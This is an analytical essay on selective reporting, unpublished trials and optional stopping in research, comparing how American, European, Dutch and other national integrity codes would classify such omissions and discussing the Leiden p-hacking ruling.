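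Eleven years later, the problem was still common in leading medical journals. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five of these journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome after a trial begins if they say so and explain why, so Goldacre and colleagues counted every openly declared change as correct. By that standard, researchers had correctly reported only 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

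Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

Some of the editors' reasons were weak. Editors at the *New England Journal* said that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol themselves, but this took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. They and the editors of *JAMA* also cited lack of space, which is hard to reconcile with all the unplanned outcomes they printed. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* had a better argument. They said that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes discover that they planned to measure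 the wrong thing. That is a good reason to let researchers change an outcome, but not a reason to leave the change unreported.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed replies from 20 of the research teams and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. But they were a party to the dispute, and some of the replies made reasonable objections. One team said it had fixed its outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. CONSORT still required the team to declare any changes made after the trial began, but researchers who haven't seen the results can't choose outcomes based on them. Another team objected that Goldacre and colleagues counted each time point as a separate outcome. The team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, so counting this way gave 21 undeclared outcomes.

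COMPare therefore measured undeclared changes, not how often researchers made them to get a better result. The COMPare team deliberately did not speculate about motives. The replies suggest that many researchers didn't understand the rules, so a committee would find it difficult to infer an intention to deceive from a switched outcome alone.

### Unpublished studies

Suppose twenty laboratories test the same useless treatment, and only the one that gets a significant result publishes it. That laboratory's paper may be accurate in every respect, with one planned outcome and a fixed sample size. Readers will still be misled, because they can't see the other nineteen studies.

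Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance and later submit the results of the planned analyses. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the FDA's reviews to find 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and then looked for the matching journal articles.

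The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those had been published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 were published as positive, and only three were published as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would therefore have seen 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, presented as positive, when the FDA had judged only 38 of 74, or 51%, to be so.

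In all 11 misleading papers, the planned primary outcome was not significant, and the paper presented a different, positive result as if it were the primary outcome. Nine of the papers left out the planned outcome entirely, and two reported it less prominently.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits. The average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published effect was about a third too large. The drugs still beat the placebo in the complete data, but a doctor weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects needs to know how large the benefit is.

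Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit their negative trials or the journals had rejected them. Other evidence suggests that researchers and their sponsors are mostly responsible for non-publication. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* reports that, in two groups of studies with data on submission, 97% to 99% of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal. This helps explain why some critics want to call non-publication itself misconduct.

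### What researchers admit to

Most comparisons of protocols with papers are in medicine. In other fields, much of the evidence comes from asking researchers what they have done. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) reports that 94% of the American psychologists surveyed by John and colleagues in 2012 admitted to at least one questionable research practice. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) reports a figure of 88% when the survey was repeated in Italy. Both figures include milder practices, such as rounding down a p-value, as well as optional stopping and selective reporting. In later surveys on the same model, the share of researchers who admitted to any particular practice ranged from 9% to 64%.

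Other surveys give much lower totals. A 2009 meta-analysis found that about a third of scientists admitted to questionable practices, and Schneider and colleagues cite a more recent one that found 12.5%. The surveys behind these averages asked about different practices over different periods, so the lower figure is poor evidence that researchers' conduct has improved.

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch survey of researchers in every field, with 6,813 completed questionnaires. Respondents rated how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable practices over the previous three years, from 1 for never to 7 for always, and a score of 5 or more counted as frequent. Just over half (51.3%) frequently engaged in at least one practice. The most common frequent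 practice, at 17.5%, was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues also estimated that 4.2% had falsified data or results at least once in those three years. For this question they used a randomised response method, which adds chance to each person's answer so that nobody can tell what any individual has done. The estimate is not directly comparable with the 17.5%, because a single act of falsification was enough to count towards the 4.2%, but a single unsubmitted study was not enough to count towards the 17.5%.

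The strongest criticism of the surveys is that people confuse having done something once with doing it regularly. Schneider and colleagues credit this argument to Fiedler and Schwarz, who say that the share of researchers who admit to a practice should be multiplied by how often they repeat it. If 60% of psychologists have ever dropped an outcome, but do so in one study out of ten, the practice affects 6% of studies.

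Schneider and colleagues surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries to measure how many used questionable practices and how often. About nine in ten admitted to at least one such practice in recent publications. Rates that accounted for frequency were about a third as high on average. Schneider and colleagues concluded that most researchers use several of these practices occasionally, with no sign that they use particular ones systematically.

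Self-reports can also be too low. The 42 trialists who wrongly told Chan and colleagues that they had no unreported outcomes would have looked innocent in a survey. Most researchers also didn't answer the surveys, and those with something to hide may be less inclined to reply. The response rate was 21% at the Dutch institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate it, 22% in Denmark, and only 4% in the other countries Schneider surveyed.

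Optional stopping might be rarer than the surveys imply. In *How Prevalent Is Dumb P-Hacking?*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack calls it a "dumb" way to p-hack because it uses up participants and often fails anyway. He points out that it is more efficient to run many small studies and hide the failures, or to measure several outcomes. He examined results from the most cited articles of 71 social psychologists. If these psychologists had tested after every few participants and stopped at the first significant result, many of the studies would have been tiny. Instead, sample sizes clustered around 40, 80 and 100, which look like rules of thumb.

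This is good evidence against constant checking, but not against occasionally adding a batch of participants. The psychologist with the breathing exercises took her first look at forty students. If she had found a significant result then, her study would have joined the cluster at 40. Schimmack himself thinks some researchers peeked, because the number of studies fell as sample sizes rose. He also estimated that the studies had, on average, a 26% chance of reaching significance, whereas 89% of the published results were significant. So even if optional stopping was uncommon, many results must have been left out in some other way.

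### How registration exposes omissions

Chan and colleagues needed an ethics committee's files to find the missing outcomes, and Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's. Preregistration lets anyone make similar checks. The researcher records her hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and analysis before she knows the results, and a public website stores the plan with a date. If the psychologist registers five measures and reports one, a reader can list the other four. If she registers a sample of a hundred students and stops at seventy, the reader can ask why. If she never publishes, the entry still shows that she planned a study.

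Medicine has gone furthest in requiring researchers to disclose their plans and results. Leading medical journals made it a condition of publication that trials be registered before the first patient enrols, and between 2009 and 2011 some began to require the protocol too, as *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* recounts. Many places, including the United States, require registration by law. A 2007 American law also requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on the public registry, whether or not a journal publishes them.

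Registered Reports address the journal's part in the problem. Before anyone has the results, the journal reviews the research plan and agrees to publish the study. The researcher then has little reason to hunt for a significant result, and the editor can't reject the paper for lacking one.

Registration seems to help, but researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Catalog of Bias cites a study in which the odds of publication were 4.5 times as high for registered trials as for unregistered ones. The plausible range was wide, from 1.1 to 18, and conscientious researchers may be more likely both to register and to publish. A 2013 comparison of 152 surgical trials with their registry entries found that the outcomes differed in 75, and in 21 of those the changes favoured significant results. In COMPare, researchers declared only 14% of the outcomes they added.

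A registry is also of little use if the plan is vague or if there are several plans. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. Its researchers could have picked whichever set matched their results. A protocol normally gives more detail than a registry entry, but only 29 of the 67 trials in COMPare had a publicly available protocol from before the trial.

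### When an omission is defensible

Researchers can't report everything, and some changes improve a study. Chan and colleagues accept that a researcher may drop even a primary outcome if a practical obstacle prevents her from measuring it, or if new evidence shows that the measure is unreliable. They object to dropping it without saying so, because readers then can't judge whether the reason was good.

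Suppose the psychologist's heart-rate monitors break on the second day. She can leave out the readings and say in one sentence that the monitors failed. If she says nothing, a reader who finds heart rate in her registered plan can't tell whether the monitors broke or she left out an unwelcome result. Readers can also check a stated reason, and they would have reason to question this one if she used the same readings in another paper.

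Two of the studies above show how easily researchers can disclose a change. Goldacre and colleagues reported that they had added two outcomes to COMPare that were not in their original plan. Schneider and colleagues listed six departures from their preregistration. They had discarded the results of one experiment within the survey because they had run it badly, and they admitted that they couldn't adequately explain the faults. A sceptical reader might wonder what the discarded results showed, but knows that they exist.

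The psychologist doesn't have to report pilot work that only checked whether the monitors fit on a student's wrist, since it produced no evidence about breathing exercises. But if she ran a small study that compared the exercises with sitting quietly, found no difference, and only then began to call it a pilot, she should report it.

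## What research-integrity codes say

The psychologist with the breathing exercises could face a complaint for leaving out four of her five measures, or for stopping at seventy students without telling readers how she reached that number. Whether a committee may call either practice misconduct depends first on where she works. An American committee would have to classify it as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A Dutch committee could start from any of several dozen standards and then decide how serious the breach was. Most definitions of misconduct cover omitted results in some form, but the main ones do not mention stopping rules.

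### The American definition

The US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, adopted a definition of misconduct in 1989. According to the textbook chapter *Scientific fraud and questionable research practices*, the definition covered fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and "other practices that seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept in proposing, conducting or reporting research. It excluded honest error and honest differences in interpreting data.

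The clause about other practices was broad enough to cover almost any misleading report. But it compared conduct with common practice, so it would have worked worst where a bad practice was widespread. If most psychologists in 1989 kept adding participants until a result became significant, one who did the same was not deviating from common practice. Critics objected instead that the clause was vague and did nothing to settle disagreements about what counted as fraud. The 1992 National Academies panel had also wanted it removed.

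In 1995 a federal commission chaired by the physician Kenneth Ryan proposed a wider definition of research misconduct, based on misappropriation, interference and misrepresentation. A researcher would commit misrepresentation if she stated a significant falsehood, or omitted a fact so that her account as a whole amounted to one, with intent to deceive or reckless disregard for the truth. This definition fits both optional stopping and selective reporting, because the missing fact could be a measurement, an outcome or the reason she stopped collecting data, as long as its absence made the whole paper misleading. Scientific societies objected that the definition was too broad, and the government did not adopt it.

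The White House published a single policy for all federal agencies in December 2000. It limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. A finding also requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that her conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of her research community. Under the 1989 clause, a serious departure from accepted practice could be an offence in itself. Since 2000, such a departure has not been enough for a finding of misconduct, but a researcher who did only what her research community accepts has a defence.

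The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases for the Public Health Service, revised its rule in 2024, and institutions had to comply from January 2026. Most of the changes concern procedure. The new rule also defines terms such as "recklessly" and excludes self-plagiarism and authorship disputes from research misconduct, but the definition of falsification is essentially unchanged since 2000.

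President Trump's executive order on "Gold Standard Science", issued in May 2025, also defines scientific misconduct as the same three offences. It requires federal agencies to ensure that the science they produce and rely on is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and accepting of negative results. An agency scientist who withheld a disappointing result would be acting against those principles, but would commit misconduct only if withholding it already counted as falsification. University researchers with federal grants remain under the 2000 policy and the rules that agencies base on it.

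### What "omitting data or results" covers

Under the American definition, a researcher commits falsification if she manipulates research materials, equipment or processes, or changes or omits data or results, so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. Whether selective reporting counts as falsification depends on the part about omission.

The definition mentions both data and results. The psychologist's heart-rate readings are data, and the difference between the two groups is a result. If she deposited all five sets of readings in a public archive but wrote up only the heart-rate comparison, she would have omitted no data, but her paper would still omit four results.

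The research record includes laboratory notes and grant proposals as well as journal articles. The psychologist would have a weak defence if she argued that the record as a whole is accurate because her notebook lists all five measures. A journal article is itself part of the record, and its readers can't see her notebook.

The condition about accurate representation matters most, because every paper omits something and a rule against all omissions would make every scientist guilty. Desmond and Dierickx write in *Research Integrity Codes of Conduct in Europe* that honest communication doesn't require scientists to chronicle the whole research process in their papers, which they call pedantry. Under the American wording, the psychologist may leave out her check that the monitors fit, because her paper is just as accurate without it, but it is less accurate without the four measures.

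On a plain reading, the definition covers much of what researchers call selective reporting. Yet textbooks and committees often put the same conduct in the milder category of questionable research practices. *Scientific fraud and questionable research practices* appears to put it in both. Its section on falsification includes Babbage's "cooking", which it describes as cherry-picking data to reach a desired finding. A few pages later, the chapter lists "selective reporting" as a questionable practice and describes it as reporting only some of a study's data and results, typically the positive ones. It is hard to see how anyone could cook data without also reporting selectively.

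The American definition of falsification treats omitting "results" the same as omitting "data", so it doesn't support classing dropped observations as falsification and dropped outcomes as only questionable. Many scientists seem to feel that dropping observations is worse, perhaps because deleting a student's exam mark looks more like tampering. But a researcher who reports only the best of twenty outcomes can mislead readers more than one who deletes two students with inconvenient marks from a large sample.

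The same chapter cites Larivée and Baruffaldi (1993), who argue that falsification can include the misuse of statistical tests. Their reading would cover reporting a p-value without correcting for four undisclosed looks at the data. It would also cover many incompetent analyses, unless a committee could distinguish incompetence from falsification.

### The European Code

ALLEA, a federation of European academies, produced the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity with the European Science Foundation in 2011 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. The code is the standard for research that the European Commission funds, and many countries have their own codes.

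The 2011 edition had three categories of violation, which Desmond and Dierickx list as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, failure to meet clear ethical and legal requirements, and "minor misdemeanours". The background paper for that edition separated the worst violations from poor practices, such as improper research design and "carelessness in observation and analysis", and allowed for countries to handle poor practices according to their own traditions. Desmond and Dierickx call this a core-periphery model, in which all of Europe should agree on the principles, good practices and definition of misconduct, but each country may decide what counts as merely questionable. The model does not specify whether selective reporting is misconduct or merely questionable.

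The 2017 edition defines falsification more precisely. The definition, as quoted in PRINTEGER's *Falsification*, includes manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, and "changing, omitting or suppressing data or results without justification". The 2023 edition added manipulating images and otherwise kept the definition much the same.

The European and American definitions differ more than they appear to. The American definition depends on whether the omission makes the record inaccurate, while the European one depends on whether the researcher had a justification. If the psychologist with the broken heart-rate monitors left out the readings without mentioning them, an American committee would ask whether readers were misled about the research. A European committee could stop once it learned that the monitors had really broken, because she had a justification even though she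 never gave it to her readers.

The European wording can also be stricter than the American. If a researcher leaves out a trivial duplicate measure for no particular reason, the paper is just as accurate without it, so she is safe under the American wording. Read literally, the European wording makes the omission falsification, though no sensible committee would pursue it. "Without justification" also leaves the committee to decide which justifications are good enough, since a page limit is a kind of justification, and so is the wish to tell a coherent story.

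The 2017 edition also separately lists other unacceptable practices. Desmond and Dierickx's labels for these include withholding results, citing selectively, exaggerating the importance of findings, misrepresentation, manipulating authorship and supporting predatory journals. They found fourteen categories in total, counting fabrication, falsification and plagiarism as one. None of the fourteen labels refers to statistics or to when a researcher stops collecting data.

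The list makes selective reporting harder to classify. A researcher who "suppresses" a result commits falsification, while one who "withholds" it commits one of the other unacceptable practices, yet the two verbs mean nearly the same thing. A committee might distinguish the two by saying that the psychologist suppresses results when she publishes a study without four of its outcomes, and withholds them when she doesn't publish the study at all. Non-publication would then be the lesser offence, although a missing trial can mislead a doctor reading about antidepressants just as badly as a missing outcome.

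PRINTEGER, a European project on research integrity, is more lenient than the definition it quotes. It describes "result selection", in which a researcher publishes only the results that support her hypothesis, as a derivative of falsification that is less severe and sometimes in a grey area. It treats "mining", or searching a large dataset for significant relations, the same way. The definition itself has no exception for milder forms of omission, so the grey area comes from how people apply it.

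### The Dutch Code grades the breach

The standards for good research practice in the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity (2018) require researchers to do justice to all the results they obtain. Researchers may not remove or change results without an explicit and proper justification, and they must be open about relevant unreported data that could support different conclusions. They must also be transparent about the methods and procedures they followed.

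Requiring an explicit justification closes the gap in the European wording. A Dutch psychologist whose monitors broke has a good reason for omitting the readings, but she also has to state it. If she doesn't, she has committed a minor breach of the standard.

The Dutch code sorts breaches mainly by seriousness, whereas most codes sort them by type, so that a committee first decides whether the conduct was falsification. According to ENRIO's *Country Report Netherlands*, failing to comply with one or more of the standards is research misconduct in serious cases, of which fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are only the clearest examples. A less serious breach may be a "questionable research practice", and the least serious is a "minor shortcoming". Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct.

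Section 5.2 of the code lists what a committee should weigh when choosing between these grades. Theاconsiderations include how far the researcher departed from the standard, whether she did so deliberately or carelessly, and the possible consequences for the validity of the research, for trust in science and for other people. The committee should also consider what she stood to gain, how seriously her discipline regards the breach, her experience, and whether her institution failed in its own duties. Dropping the same outcome could therefore be a minor shortcoming for a first-year doctoral student with a negligent supervisor and misconduct for a professor who sells a course in breathing exercises.

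"Questionable research practice" has a different meaning in the Netherlands. Under the definition by Nagy and colleagues, a practice normally stops being questionable once a field prohibits it. Under the Dutch code, a questionable practice is by definition a breach, and a committee reaches that verdict after a complaint. A Dutch researcher therefore can't defend herself by saying that what she did was only questionable.

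This flexibility means that two reasonable committees could weigh the same considerations differently and give identical papers different grades. The researcher also can't tell beforehand which grade her conduct would receive. Outcomes are easier to predict from a list of fixed offences, though a list can be unpredictable too if its items overlap, as they do in the European Code.

The Netherlands has since revised the code. In *Share your thoughts on the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Scientific Integrity* (2025), NWO-I invited researchers to comment on a draft after an evaluation found that people greatly appreciated the existing code but it could be updated and strengthened. Bergshoeff (2026), in *Nieuwe gedragscode voor wetenschap benadrukt ‘eigenheid en autonomie’*, reports that the Dutch academy of sciences presented the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 20 October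 2026. The core principles are the same, but institutions have more responsibility for protecting researchers from improper pressure.

The consultation draft, *Conceptversie NGWI 2026* (2025), reduced the 61 standards to 44. It kept the duty to do justice to all results and moved the rule about removing results under the heading of falsification. In the draft, researchers falsify if they remove or change data or results, or manipulate materials, equipment or processes, "zonder expliciete rechtvaardiging" (without explicit justification). Falsification is, "as a rule", a violation of research integrity. A separate standard requires researchers to be transparent about data they collected under their research design but did not report, if those data could lead to other conclusions.

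That last standard describes the psychologist's omission of four measures almost exactly. But the draft leaves room for argument about whether the omission is also falsification, because it lists this standard under reporting research and the ban on falsification under conducting it. A committee could conclude that removing results from a dataset is falsification and that leaving them out of an article is a breach of transparency. Or it could decide that a result left out of the article has been removed without an explicit justification, which would make the omission falsification too.

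The drafters limited the conduct that can lead to sanctions because overly strict rules could obstruct groundbreaking research and restrict academic freedom. Complaints can concern only individual researchers, not institutions or journals. The draft also keeps the 2018 code in force for research that began before the new code takes effect. If the final version does the same, Dutch committees will apply the 2018 standards for years, since complaints often concern old papers.

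### Six other countries

Other national rules differ most in how they describe omission and in what they do with breaches that fall short of misconduct.

| Country and text | Omitted results | Statistics or stopping | How a breach ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: university rectors' model rules (1998) | Selecting and rejecting unwanted results without disclosing it is an example of falsification | Not in the definition | Misconduct |
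| Denmark: Research Misconduct Act (2017) | Falsification, if the omission makes the research misleading | Not in the definition | Misconduct; lesser breaches are questionable practices |
| Sweden: law on research misconduct (2019) | Falsification is an offence, but the law does not define it | Not in the definition | Misconduct, if it is a serious deviation from good practice |
| Finland: national guidelines (2012, revised 2023) | Falsification, if the results are essential to the conclusions | Not in the definition | Misconduct; a lower category covers disregard for good practice |
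| United Kingdom: Concordat to Support Research Integrity (2019, revised 2025) | Suppressing relevant results is misrepresentation | Not named, though presenting a flawed interpretation of data can count | Misconduct |
| Australia: Code for the Responsible Conduct of Research (2018) | Falsification and misrepresentation of data are breaches, with no separate rule on omission | Not in the definition | Breach; misconduct if serious and intentional, reckless or negligent |

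The German wording is the clearest on selective reporting. It names rejecting unwanted results without disclosure, which amounts to cooking. A German researcher may discard a result she dislikes if she tells readers that she did. The German Research Foundation's 2019 code adds that researchers should document results that don't support their hypothesis.

Before 2017, Denmark's rules on scientific dishonesty went further, covering undisclosed discarding of unwanted results and undisclosed, unusual and misleading use of statistical methods. The second phrase is probably the closest any country has come to describing the offence in the seventy-student paper, because the researcher reported a misleading p-value and didn't disclose how she got it. But she would have had a defence if her colleagues did the same, because the rule required the use to be "unusual". The 2017 act dropped the phrase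 on statistical methods and returned to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

The British approach resembles the Ryan Commission's in treating misrepresentation as a form of misconduct, so it can cover results that a researcher left out but never altered without broadening the definition of "falsification". The Swedish law leaves more to the national board that decides cases, and the board has relied on the European Code for definitions the law doesn't provide.

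Every country in the table still expects researchers to describe their methods accurately, and undisclosed optional stopping breaches that expectation. But committees have to work out for themselves that a general duty of honesty applies to this particular statistical practice, and members who learned statistics in the same field as the accused may not see that it does.

### How far the codes agree

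Desmond and Dierickx systematically compared the codes of European countries. They searched for codes in 32 countries using six methods, including checking the websites of research councils and national academies, and found 153 documents, updating the search until August 2020. For each country they chose one leading document, preferring those written for individual researchers over those written for institutions, and asked local experts to check the choice.

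Twenty-four countries had a leading document. Four of these were older than the first European Code, so Desmond and Dierickx compared the other twenty with the edition of the Code in force when each appeared. They checked whether each document copied the Code's principles, its categories of good practice and its categories of misconduct. Only two of these sixty comparisons showed a match. Ireland had copied the principles of the 2011 edition and Portugal those of the 2017 edition. No country had copied the categories of misconduct.

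They required literal copying because earlier comparisons had depended on debatable judgements, such as whether "honesty" and "openness" are the same value. Their method is easy to repeat, but it exaggerates disagreement. The Netherlands lists "scrupulousness" where the European Code has "reliability", and they count this as a difference even though both may require the same conduct. The figure of two matches out of sixty shows how rarely countries borrowed the wording, but it is much weaker evidence of disagreement.

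Every national document treated fabrication, falsification and plagiarism as misconduct, but they overlapped little beyond that. The 2017 European Code has thirteen other categories, and only conflicts of interest, manipulation of authorship and misrepresentation appeared in more than one of the ten national documents published since. "Withholding results", the category closest to selective reporting, therefore appeared in at most one. Four of the ten listed only three types of misconduct, while some listed more than ten.

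Desmond and Dierickx conclude that the codes diverge on almost everything except what counts as egregious misconduct. Even that agreement is limited for selective reporting. All the codes condemn falsification, but depending on the country, falsification may include an omission that misleads readers, one without justification, or one without a stated justification. Two codes can therefore disagree about whether the psychologist's paper involves falsification.

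The documents also serve different purposes, which explains some of the variation. Sweden's leading document runs to about 44,000 words and discusses several ways of defining misconduct. Norway's has fewer than 900 words of brief advice, and cannot reasonably be expected to settle whether an undisclosed interim test is falsification.

Desmond and Dierickx consider a more cynical explanation, that codes are just for show and nobody minds what is in them. They think honest disagreement about a hard subject is more plausible, but they admit that the texts don't rule out the cynical view, since few codes give reasons for departing from the European one. They add that the right list of offences depends on the purpose of sanctions. If a finding of misconduct is meant to punish and deter, a committee needs strong evidence and a short list, or honest researchers will become afraid, whereas a longer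 list does less harm if the finding is meant to educate. Codes rarely state which purpose they serve.

### Two complaints under three codes

Suppose a colleague of the psychologist files two complaints, one about the four outcomes missing from the heart-rate paper and the other about the undisclosed looks at the data in the seventy-student paper.

The complaint about the missing outcomes has some support under the American policy, because she omitted results and the paper gives the impression that she set out to study heart rate. Her best reply is that she did not depart significantly from accepted practice. In the survey by John and colleagues, psychologists readily defended dropping measures, so she might well find some willing to speak for her. The committee would then have to decide whether "accepted practice" means what researchers do or what they say others should do. If she had been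 reporting a clinical trial in a journal that endorses the CONSORT guidelines, her field's written standards would count against her, and the omission would be much harder to excuse.

The European Code has no such test of custom. She left the results out because they were disappointing, which does not justify omitting them, so on a plain reading she committed falsification. A lenient committee could instead find that she withheld results and classify the case as one of the other unacceptable practices. The two phrases give the committee no basis for choosing between these findings.

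A Dutch committee would have the least trouble finding a breach, since she failed to do justice to all her results and did not disclose the unreported ones. Deciding how to classify the breach would be harder. The omission made her evidence look much stronger than it was, and it occurred in a scientific article. Both facts count against her, while the leniency of her discipline counts in her favour. "Questionable research practice" seems the most likely finding for a single paper, but misconduct would be a realistic possibility if she had done this repeatedly or profited from the result.

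The codes differ more on the stopping complaint. The American definition fits it badly because the paper includes every student and every exam mark. The colleague could argue that the experimenter omitted results by leaving out the tests at forty, fifty and sixty students. That reading is possible, but she would reply that those tests were earlier versions of the published result, calculated from data that the final test also includes. The colleague could also argue that she manipulated a research process by using the results to decide when to stop. But an experimenter can have good reasons to stop early, so whether stopping early counts as "manipulating" would have to depend on whether she told anyone.

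The American committee would have trouble classifying even a direct lie as misconduct. If she had written that she planned on seventy students from the start, she would have made a false statement in a scientific paper. But the statement would have been about her plan, and fabrication and falsification mostly concern data, results and the conduct of the research. The Ryan Commission's "misrepresentation" would easily have covered the lie. It would also have covered her silence about the stopping rule, if the committee agreed that the omission made the paper's overall account of its error rate false.

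The European definition uses nearly the same words, so it has the same gap. Of the other unacceptable practices, misrepresentation is the closest fit, but the committee would have to explain what she misrepresented. A Dutch committee can avoid these arguments because its code requires researchers to be transparent about the procedure they followed, and she wasn't. It could find a breach without deciding whether an interim p-value is a result or whether a stopping rule is a process, and go straight to how serious the breach was.

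All three codes can be read as classing serious omissions as misconduct, although a researcher may be cleared under the American code's defence of accepted practice. The Dutch code directly supports a finding of misconduct for optional stopping, while under the other two that finding depends on how their wording is interpreted.

These differences matter in practice when researchers from several countries write a paper together. Desmond and Dierickx found that the German, Austrian, Finnish and Norwegian documents include negligent violations, while the Irish and British ones require a conscious intention to deceive. If the psychologist and her co-authors sincerely believed that looking at the data early was harmless, a co-author in Germany could be at risk of a misconduct finding, while one in Ireland would not. Austrian guidelines also make all co-authors jointly responsible for a publication,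 while the main French documents contain no such rule. The 2011 European Code addressed such differences by having the case investigated in the project leader's country. ALLEA removed this provision in 2017, and Desmond and Dierickx think it probably did so because it is legally difficult for one country's committee to investigate a researcher employed in another.

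## What committees and courts have decided

Even if the psychologist's seventy-student paper fits the wording of a code, a committee would still have to prove its case against her. Few committees have ruled on optional stopping. The best-known decision came in a Leiden case that also involved invented experiments and unauthorised blood samples. Some of the heaviest penalties for selective reporting have come from American courts, which don't apply integrity codes.

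### What an American committee must prove

Under the federal definition of research misconduct, an American institution has to prove that a researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarized, that this departed significantly from accepted practice, and that she acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof for each element is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. A researcher who claims she made an honest mistake has to prove that to the same standard.

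The standard of proof is rarely the main obstacle in a case of selective reporting, because a committee can compare the five measures in the psychologist's files with the one in her paper. Optional stopping is harder to detect because a dataset of seventy students looks the same whether she tested it once or four times. A committee would need dated output from her statistical software, emails about recruiting more students, or testimony from a colleague who watched her do it.

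A misconduct case based on optional stopping usually fails because the practice doesn't meet the definition of falsification. Selective reporting fits the definition better, but the case may still fail if there isn't enough evidence that the researcher departed from accepted practice or had the required state of mind.

The 2024 revision of the Public Health Service rules makes it somewhat harder to defend a practice as customary. It ties accepted practices to professional codes and to norms across the whole community of researchers who seek the agency's funding. The psychologist therefore could not rely on the habits of her own laboratory, though she could still point out that researchers in many other fields admit to the same practices.

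The revision also defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. If her supervisor taught her to drop weak measures and she never questioned it, she may not have known of any risk. Such ignorance is plausible even among people who later become experts. Lakens began his doctorate in 2005, 36 years after Armitage and his colleagues published their calculations. In *P-hacking and optional stopping have been judged violations of scientific integrity* (2020), he recalls that during his doctorate he was "pretty oblivious" to the effect of optional stopping on error rates.

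Her state of mind would be much easier to prove if a co-author had warned her, or if she had signed a false statement that she had reported every measure. In Times Higher Education's *Reprimand for ‘p-hacking’ is ‘important moment’ for science* (2020), David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, argues that an author who has been told of a major error and untruthfully denies it might be committing a form of falsification. On that view, the committee could concentrate on what she said after the complaint, when she could no longer claim ignorance.

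### The Leiden ruling

The Leiden case concerned an assistant professor at the university's Institute of Psychology, whom Dutch university newspapers named as Lorenza Colzato. She left Leiden in 2017, according to Cursor (2022), the newspaper of Eindhoven University of Technology. Three close colleagues reported their suspicions to the institute's scientific director, and the university's integrity committee investigated.

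Leiden University (2019) announced in November that a researcher had committed four breaches. She had arranged for people to give blood samples without the approval that Dutch law requires from a medical ethics committee. She had failed to credit some authors of an edited book and listed others who had contributed nothing. She had repeatedly left out research results without saying so or giving a reason. Her grant applications contained results from experiments nobody had carried out and real results she had manipulated.

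*How a Leiden psychologist committed fraud* (Braun, 2019), an article in the university's newspaper, gives more detail. The blood came from 106 people. She had applied for permission to collect it, started after three months without an answer, and stopped when it became clear that she would not get permission. Before she collected any blood, she had described results from it in a grant application. The data she later collected did not show the effect she had claimed, and she eventually repaid the grant. The committee also wanted journals to retract two articles that reported far fewer participants than had taken part in the experiments.

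The committee also found optional stopping. According to the passage Braun quotes, it found that the researcher ran statistical tests continuously during an experiment and added participants to raise the chance of a significant result. She appealed to LOWI, the national board that advises Dutch institutions on integrity complaints, which agreed with the university on 28 July 2020.

Lakens translated the part of the ruling on statistics, which describes the conduct as p-hacking and an incorrect use of statistical methods. It says she added participants "with the aim of improving the chances of obtaining a statistically significant result". Leiden University's *LOWI conclusion* (2020) reports that LOWI noticed some procedural imperfections but did not think they affected the findings. The university then made its decision final.

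Times Higher Education described the ruling as apparently a first for the Netherlands and possibly for Europe. Lakens called it a turning point, but he also said that probably nobody would have heard of the case without the researcher's more serious breaches, for which she had already faced an investigation. The university's two public statements each list four breaches, and neither list mentions continuous testing. The ruling therefore shows that optional stopping can violate scientific integrity, but it doesn't show that a university would pursue someone who had done nothing else wrong.

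The ruling's wording also describes much of what a doctor does in a properly planned sequential trial. In the translated passage, only the word "incorrectly" distinguishes the Leiden researcher's conduct from the doctor's, so a committee that wants to use the ruling as a precedent would do better to state explicitly that adjustment and disclosure were missing.

### Which Dutch code applied

The researcher's optional stopping probably received no grade on the scale Dutch universities now use, which classes breaches as misconduct, questionable practices or minor shortcomings. That scale is part of the current code, which took effect on 1 October 2018, and earlier research still falls under the previous code. She arranged the blood samples in 2016 and left Leiden in 2017.

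The standards for her later work at Leiden were therefore those in VSNU's *The Netherlands Code of Conduct for Academic Practice* (2004), as the Dutch universities' association revised it in October 2014. However, the university's 2019 statement uses the English title of the 2018 code, and Lakens also links the case to that code. That code was in force when the committee reported, so it may have guided the procedure, but that wouldn't make its standards apply to experiments done years earlier.

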